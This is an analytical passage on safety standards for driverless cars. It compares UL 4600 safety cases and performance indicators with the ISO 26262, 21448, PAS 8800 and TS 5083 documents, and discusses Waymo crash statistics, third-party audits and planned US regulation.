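If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but happens not to hit them, that failure is a leading indicator, because it gives warning before anyone is hurt. A crash is a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what later happened. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for the Volkswagen group, point out that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an SPI, and that a warning may come too late to prevent a loss. They propose indicators that check the other indicators. One of these would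 raise an alarm whenever a serious incident occurred and no SPI lower in the safety case had given warning.

SPIs also affect the decision to release a vehicle. A developer can be confident of a very low rate of fatal crashes only after driving enormous distances, which requires releasing the vehicle. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, consider a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the tests. If many different events are that rare, the fleet will keep encountering new ones.

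Koopman and Wagner would release the vehicle while some of this uncertainty remains, under four conditions. The developer must test and simulate as much as practicable, so that the expected risk is acceptable. Engineers must follow established practice, including standards such as ISO 26262 for the conventional software. The company must monitor the fleet through SPIs and respond to near misses without waiting for crashes. It also needs a safety culture strong enough to act on bad news. They rule out setting a low standard at release on the promise that updates will fix problems later.

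They call the result a "positive trust balance", meaning that people trust the vehicle at least as much as they trust human drivers. This is more candid than claiming certainty on the first day. But other road users bear the risk while the uncertainty shrinks. They also cannot check a company's safety culture when its assessor is an employee and its safety case is confidential.

### Who decides what "safe" means

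UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, and the developer defines what is acceptable in the safety case it writes. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this "gives latitude" to the developer. In principle, a developer could set a target of twice the human crash rate, show that the car meets it, and conform to the standard.

UL regards the level of risk society should accept as a policy question, which a technical standard cannot settle. UL 4600 does at least require the developer to put a target in writing. A regulator could dispute that target, but only with access to the document, which the standard doesn't guarantee.

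Koopman and Widen want to change the definition itself. They start from incidents on American roads. In one, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit them too. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging them underneath. Another robotaxi followed the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the rear half and drove into it. Others dragged downed power lines along the street or got stuck in wet concrete. Of the 74 cases of interference that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. Many of the incidents injured nobody, so they barely affect a calculation of expected injuries.

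Under the proposed definition, a vehicle is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A constraint is a limit that the people affected place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. In a hypothetical city with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, robotaxis might cut the total to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. Net risk would halve, but a constraint against shifting risk onto pedestrians would rule the robotaxis out. A constraint can also be a rule of conduct, such as leaving the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its lights on. In an earlier article, Koopman and Widen listed negligent driving, breaches of industry standards and ethical concerns among the problems that a good average safety record does not excuse.

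The proposal faults UL 4600 along with the ISO standards. Koopman and Widen would delete the words "in a given environment" from its definition of a safety case, because a driverless car must also behave acceptably outside the conditions it was built for. In practice, the snow example already requires much of this, so the deletion would mostly bring the definition into line with the prompts. Replacing net risk with constraints is a bigger change, because it makes it harder to hide a bad outcome for one group inside a good average. But somebody still has to decide which constraints count and what to do when two of them conflict, and if that is the developer, it keeps most of its latitude.

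### Paperwork and commercial interest

Other industries have used safety cases for longer, sometimes with poor results. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An independent review concluded in 2009 that the people preparing its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has objected more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find evidence that agrees with them. She argues that engineers should look for ways it could be unsafe.

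UL 4600 has some protection against this. Its prompts make authors consider hazards they had not thought of, and SPIs can provide evidence against a claim after its authors have stopped looking for any. Ratiu and colleagues also write a "challenge claim" against parts of their own argument, for example that restricting the fleet's operation might not be enough to prevent a loss. This is close to what Leveson asks for, but they apply it to the use of SPIs, not to the whole vehicle.

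None of this helps much if a company only wants to conform. Developers choose their own SPIs, and a weak argument can pass an audit for completeness if it mentions everything. Koopman and Widen themselves warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in whatever way costs least. This objection is serious, and the use of an internal assessor makes the problem worse.

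The drafters also had a commercial interest. The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard* noted that Edge Case Research provides tools and services for autonomous systems. A standard that requires detailed safety cases creates work for such a company, and Koopman and Wagner's 2020 paper ends by calling "strong tool support" crucial. But the standard does not require anyone to buy a particular tool or hire an outside firm, and the panel that approved it included Uber, Argo AI and Aurora, which would have had to pay for needless requirements. The commercial interest is a reason to read the text critically, but it does not show that any particular clause is wrong.

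### Whether a good crash record is enough

If driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, a long argument about why they are safe may look unnecessary. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years.

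Comparing robotaxis with human drivers was difficult because, until a rule change in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report minor scrapes that most drivers would not. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For Waymo, that left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06. At that rate Waymo would have had about 200 crashes, so chance cannot explain the difference.

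Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent overall.

In October 2026, Koopman argued that robotaxi safety studies often overlook software changes, the role of remote operators and the many miles that robotaxis drive empty, and that they use weak figures for human drivers, especially those from the pandemic years. He added that they miss the risk a car creates for others when it stops or brakes without cause, and that past results do not carry over to new cities or much larger fleets.

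These points do not all weigh equally against the IIHS study. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which inflates the 81% figure but not the 68% figure for all crashes. If Waymo's cars often braked for no reason, other drivers should run into them more often, yet the study found they were hit 40% less often than human drivers. A blocked fire engine, however, would not appear in the data. The objection about rare events is even stronger. Kalra and Paddock estimate that judging fatal crash rates takes hundreds of millions of miles, so 50 million miles are too few to compare the worst outcomes reliably.

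The record becomes harder to extend as fleets grow. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn new oddities into real problems. Before the IIHS study appeared, he had also argued that the public would judge robotaxis by individual incidents, whatever the averages showed. That prediction about public opinion does not make the averages wrong.

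The study is strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers in those places and years. The result does not apply to other companies, and outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates because they do not publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become infeasible as fleets grow. A crash record also comes too late to help a company decide whether to release its first vehicle. Waymo can use its own record as evidence in a safety case, but before it sends new software to a new city, it still has to explain why the record from earlier software and other cities applies.

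## How the ISO and UL documents are used together

A developer writing a safety case under UL 4600 needs evidence that the brakes, computers and sensors work, but the standard doesn't prescribe how to produce it. Much of that evidence comes from work under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has failed. UL 4600 then requires an argument that this work, together with everything else the vehicle's safety depends on, makes the vehicle acceptably safe. Safe Autonomy describes UL 4600 as a framework that other standards fit into rather than a replacement for them.

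### Credit for conformance

The scope of UL 4600 includes "contributions to the SAFETY CASE made by CONFORMANCE with other standards", and UL names ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 in particular. A company whose braking computer conforms to ISO 26262 can therefore cite that conformance as evidence that the car brakes when its software commands it to.

UL 4600 allows this route but does not require it. According to Safe Autonomy, most teams will probably use either ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, an American military standard for system safety. A developer may also use different functional safety standards for different subsystems, as long as each standard is acceptable for its purpose.

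Koopman and two colleagues warned in 2019 that following a standard helps only if its subject, scope and level of rigour suit the system. For example, every new car in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, but these concentrate on mechanical and electrical matters, so meeting them is poor evidence that the software is safe. The three were also wary of carmakers' private standards, which lack public scrutiny. The warning also applies to ISO 26262, because a camera's processor can conform to it even if the detector that uses the camera's images cannot recognise people.

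### A worker in yellow clothing

Koopman and Widen describe a detector whose training data included too few people wearing yellow. It might classify a construction worker as an ordinary pedestrian and miss that the worker is directing traffic, or it might not detect a person at all. If a robotaxi drives past such a worker's raised hand, engineers could find several causes, and the cause determines which standard applies.

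If a faulty camera processor corrupted the image, the car did not work as designed, so ISO 26262 applies. Engineers would give the hazard the worst controllability rating because nobody on board could have braked. They might add a self-test for the processor and a second camera on separate hardware. They would then test these changes by deliberately causing the fault and confirming that the car detects it and stops.

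If the processor was working properly and the detector handles yellow clothing badly, replacing the processor would not help. ISO 21448 covers this case. In its terms, the detector's weakness is the functional insufficiency and the yellow clothing is the triggering condition. Engineers could collect more images of workers in yellow, retrain the detector and test it at dusk or against yellow machinery. They could also add a laser sensor to keep the car from hitting any solid object, though the sensor would not identify a raised hand as a signal to stop. Or they could exclude roadworks from the operational design domain.

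As with snow, the developer would have to justify the exclusion under UL 4600. In UL's example, a developer that excludes unpaved roads without lane markings argues in its safety case that maps and geographical limits keep the car off such roads, and that the company quickly identifies any road a repaving crew has left temporarily unmarked. Roadworks are harder to exclude because a crew can set up overnight on a street the car used safely the day before, and the car must still respond safely to the first worker it meets there.

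The UL 4600 case also covers what happens after release. A dirty or misaligned lens can make a good detector miss people, so the case has to identify cleaning and inspection as contributing to safety. The standard does not cover how to make sure that technicians do this work well. A remote assistant could interpret a worker's gesture for the car, but only if the car has detected the worker and requested help. UL 4600 covers whether the car sends the right data and responds properly to the reply, and leaves the assistant's competence to other standards.

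Fleet monitoring could show whether the fix worked if the records are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to allow a manoeuvre. A log showing four errors in 50,000 decisions could mean four missed dangers, or two missed dangers and two false alarms. They found that a log that doesn't separate these types of error can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to be cautious. If the software brakes the car and nobody is hurt, analysts also cannot observe what would have happened without braking, so they have to reconstruct it, for example by simulation.

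Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

### Where the documents do not fit

UL chose terms that it meant to be compatible with the ISO standards, but some of the definitions still differ.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
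|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | Malfunctioning behaviour | Functional insufficiency | Anything that affects the vehicle's safety |
| Outcomes that count | Injury to people | Injury to people | Also damage to property or the environment, and injury to animals |
| How developers judge risk | Usually hazard by hazard | Against a criterion for SOTIF risk | For the vehicle as a whole |

A developer who copies the hazard list from the ISO work into a UL 4600 safety case will miss some losses and has to extend the analysis. For example, a robotaxi might treat the yellow tape around a fire scene as harmless plastic, drive through it and pull some equipment over. If nobody is hurt, this isn't harm under the ISO definition, but UL 4600 can count the damaged equipment as a loss.

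The difference in how developers judge risk matters more. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers usually reduce the risk of each hazard until none is unreasonable by itself, and then consider the system safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the rate at which a particular loss occurs and s is its severity. Suppose a vehicle has 500 unrelated hazards and each causes a fatal crash once in 100 million hours. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they cause a fatal crash every 200,000 hours.

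This sum is hard to calculate from ISO 26262 work because ASILs are not rates, so a developer can't add them together. The rates for software and machine-learned functions have to come from tests, simulation and fleet data, and the total is only as reliable as those estimates.

In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues found that the first edition of UL 4600 mapped onto some ISO 26262 clauses about change management and hardware development. Developers had to work out the other connections themselves.

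Radlak and colleagues preferred to extend ISO 26262. They went through the documents it requires, from the item definition to the final validation, and showed where a developer could add material on machine learning, using lane detection as an example. They argued that a separate standard would take a long time to agree on and might duplicate or contradict existing ones. Their approach suits suppliers whose customers already demand ISO 26262, but it doesn't settle how good a detector has to be, because they left the criteria for passing or failing out of scope.

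### ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI component

In 2024, ISO published its own document on machine learning in cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*). It applies to AI in safety-related systems of production vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of the AI system and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

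Much of the document concerns data. Developers specify what a dataset must contain, then design, build and check it, and maintain it after release. In the yellow-clothing example, engineers can use this process to ask which kinds of worker the images should include before they train the detector. Developers must also plan how to retrain, revalidate and reapprove the AI system when problems appear on the road.

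ISO (2024) explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead helps developers build an "assurance argument" for their particular AI system, which is effectively a safety case for a component. Developers support this argument with several categories of evidence and re-evaluate it periodically during operation.

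The older standards needed alongside ISO/PAS 8800 depend on the product. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were enough for that system, but a system with complex sensors, such as a pedestrian detector, would also need ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, so developers have to get their safety targets from elsewhere. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the assumption that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems.

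For example, suppose a car meets a road worker every 1,000 kilometres and the company accepts one collision with a worker per billion kilometres. Then at most one encounter in a million can end in a collision. If a laser sensor catches 99.9% of the workers the camera misses, the camera can miss up to one in 1,000. But the 99.9% has to hold specifically for the workers the camera misses. If barriers hide some workers from both sensors, the laser will catch a smaller share of those the camera misses, and the camera's target will be too lenient.

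### ISO/TS 5083 and the vehicle

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is closer in scope to UL 4600. It replaced a technical report from 2020 and added requirements. Developers following it define the driving feature, set criteria for acceptable risk, derive safety requirements, design the system to meet them and test it. After release, they monitor vehicles in the field, manage changes and investigate incidents. The document also gives "example solutions", including instructions for fire crews and the organisation of a robotaxi service.

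ISO/TS 5083 asks for an "ADS safety case" (ADS stands for automated driving system). Its definition is close to that in UL 4600, since both call for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that is compelling, comprehensible and valid. However, UL 4600 requires the argument to show that the system "is safe", while ISO/TS 5083 requires it to show that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety" for a given feature in a given environment. A developer could read the ISO wording as a claim about the quality of the work, although the clauses on operation make that reading harder to defend.

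ISO/TS 5083 keeps the ISO 26262 definition of harm, which is limited to people, but its definition of an incident includes property damage. It covers Levels 3 and 4, and exempts any system that was already in operation or under development when ISO published it in April 2025. Many of the robotaxis on the road today are presumably exempt.

ISO has thus adopted the form of the safety case for both the AI component and the driving system, which supports Koopman's view that conformance to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 was not enough. It has done so cautiously, in two specifications that rank below full International Standards and that ISO already lists for revision.

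Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (April 2026) proposed using the two vehicle-level documents together in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*. They consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. In their proposal, UL 4600 provides the structure of claims about the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes, and ISO/TS 5083 provides the design and testing process, risk criteria and validation measurements. They conclude that the two documents are complementary and allow a unified approach.

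Using the ISO and UL documents together makes particular sense at Level 3, because UL 4600 does not cover how well people take over the driving, while ISO/TS 5083 defines the role of the "fallback-ready user" and gives an example of user training. Only experience on the road can show whether a combined safety case makes vehicles safer.

### What developers report

Developers increasingly write safety cases and pay for outside audits. But outsiders can't tell how many companies conform to UL 4600, because the standard doesn't require them to disclose conformance.

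Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, organises its work around its own Safety Case Framework. Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* states that evidence without a claim is "simply trivia" and that a claim without evidence is baseless. Aurora's public safety report (2025) follows the same framework. In June 2026, Edge Case announced that a three-month audit had found Aurora's safety case well structured, actively maintained and in line with "industry best practices".

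Koopman recommends this kind of external review, and Edge Case knows the subject well because it helped produce UL 4600. But a favourable finding about best practice is less specific than a published assessment against each clause of the standard, and the announcement says the auditor "partnered" with the company it reviewed.

Other audits have examined a company's safety management system, which sets out who is responsible for safety and how the company handles problems. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Aurora's system in 2024. Aurora reported that the benchmark was AVSC00007, a best practice from an industry consortium. In March 2026, TÜV SÜD issued a formal recommendation for the system of Mobileye, a developer of driving technology, for Level 4 vehicles. A good system makes a sound safety case more likely, but an auditor can approve it without deciding whether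 a particular vehicle is safe.

Waymo built its approach from several methods of its own. Waymo (2020) reviewed published proposals, including UL 4600, and found no single one fully sufficient. The company divided its safety work into hardware, driving behaviour and operations. For driving behaviour, it analysed hazards, tested the software in chosen scenarios and then simulated large deployments. Before each new deployment, it reviewed the results of all its methods and used "careful safety and engineering judgment" to decide whether any unreasonable risk remained.

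The main difference from UL 4600 is how the company reaches its conclusion. An overall judgement may draw on the same evidence as a safety case, but it is harder for a reviewer to challenge step by step. Waymo has since moved towards the safety-case approach. It announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes against industry best practices and standards (Waymo, 2025).

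### Tests or safety cases

American regulators are preparing a different kind of rule. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. According to Claims Journal, which carried the interview, officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. They will first ask the public and the industry for comments. For now, NHTSA encourages developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments.

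Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. A safety case cannot provide that certainty, since two competent reviewers may disagree about whether its argument is good enough. A test can give a clear result, but only for the situation tested. A car could stop every time for a test worker in an orange vest and still miss one in a yellow vest on the street. A regulator could use tests for common situations and a safety case for the many that no test programme can include.

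Safe Autonomy answers other objections to UL 4600 that also apply to a mandate. One is that it is too early for a standard, which might lock in outdated technology. Koopman replies that UL 4600 requires no particular technology and that frequent new editions would keep it up to date. The first point is convincing, but the second has become less so because updates have slowed.

Another worry is that companies would have to reveal trade secrets. This is a stronger objection to a legal mandate than to UL 4600, which is voluntary and lets companies keep the safety case confidential. Under a mandate, they might have to disclose it if regulators wanted to read the argument themselves.

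UN members have agreed on future approval rules for autonomous cars. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* summarises the rules as requiring the cars to be at least as safe as a human driver. UL 4600 leaves this sort of policy decision about acceptable risk to others, and a developer could adopt the UN requirement as the top-level target of a safety case.

In October 2026, Koopman also criticised industry "standards" that companies write in private and that then shape federal rules. UL 4600 was developed more openly. UL released the voting draft for free, and anyone may ask to take part in revisions, although only panel members can vote.
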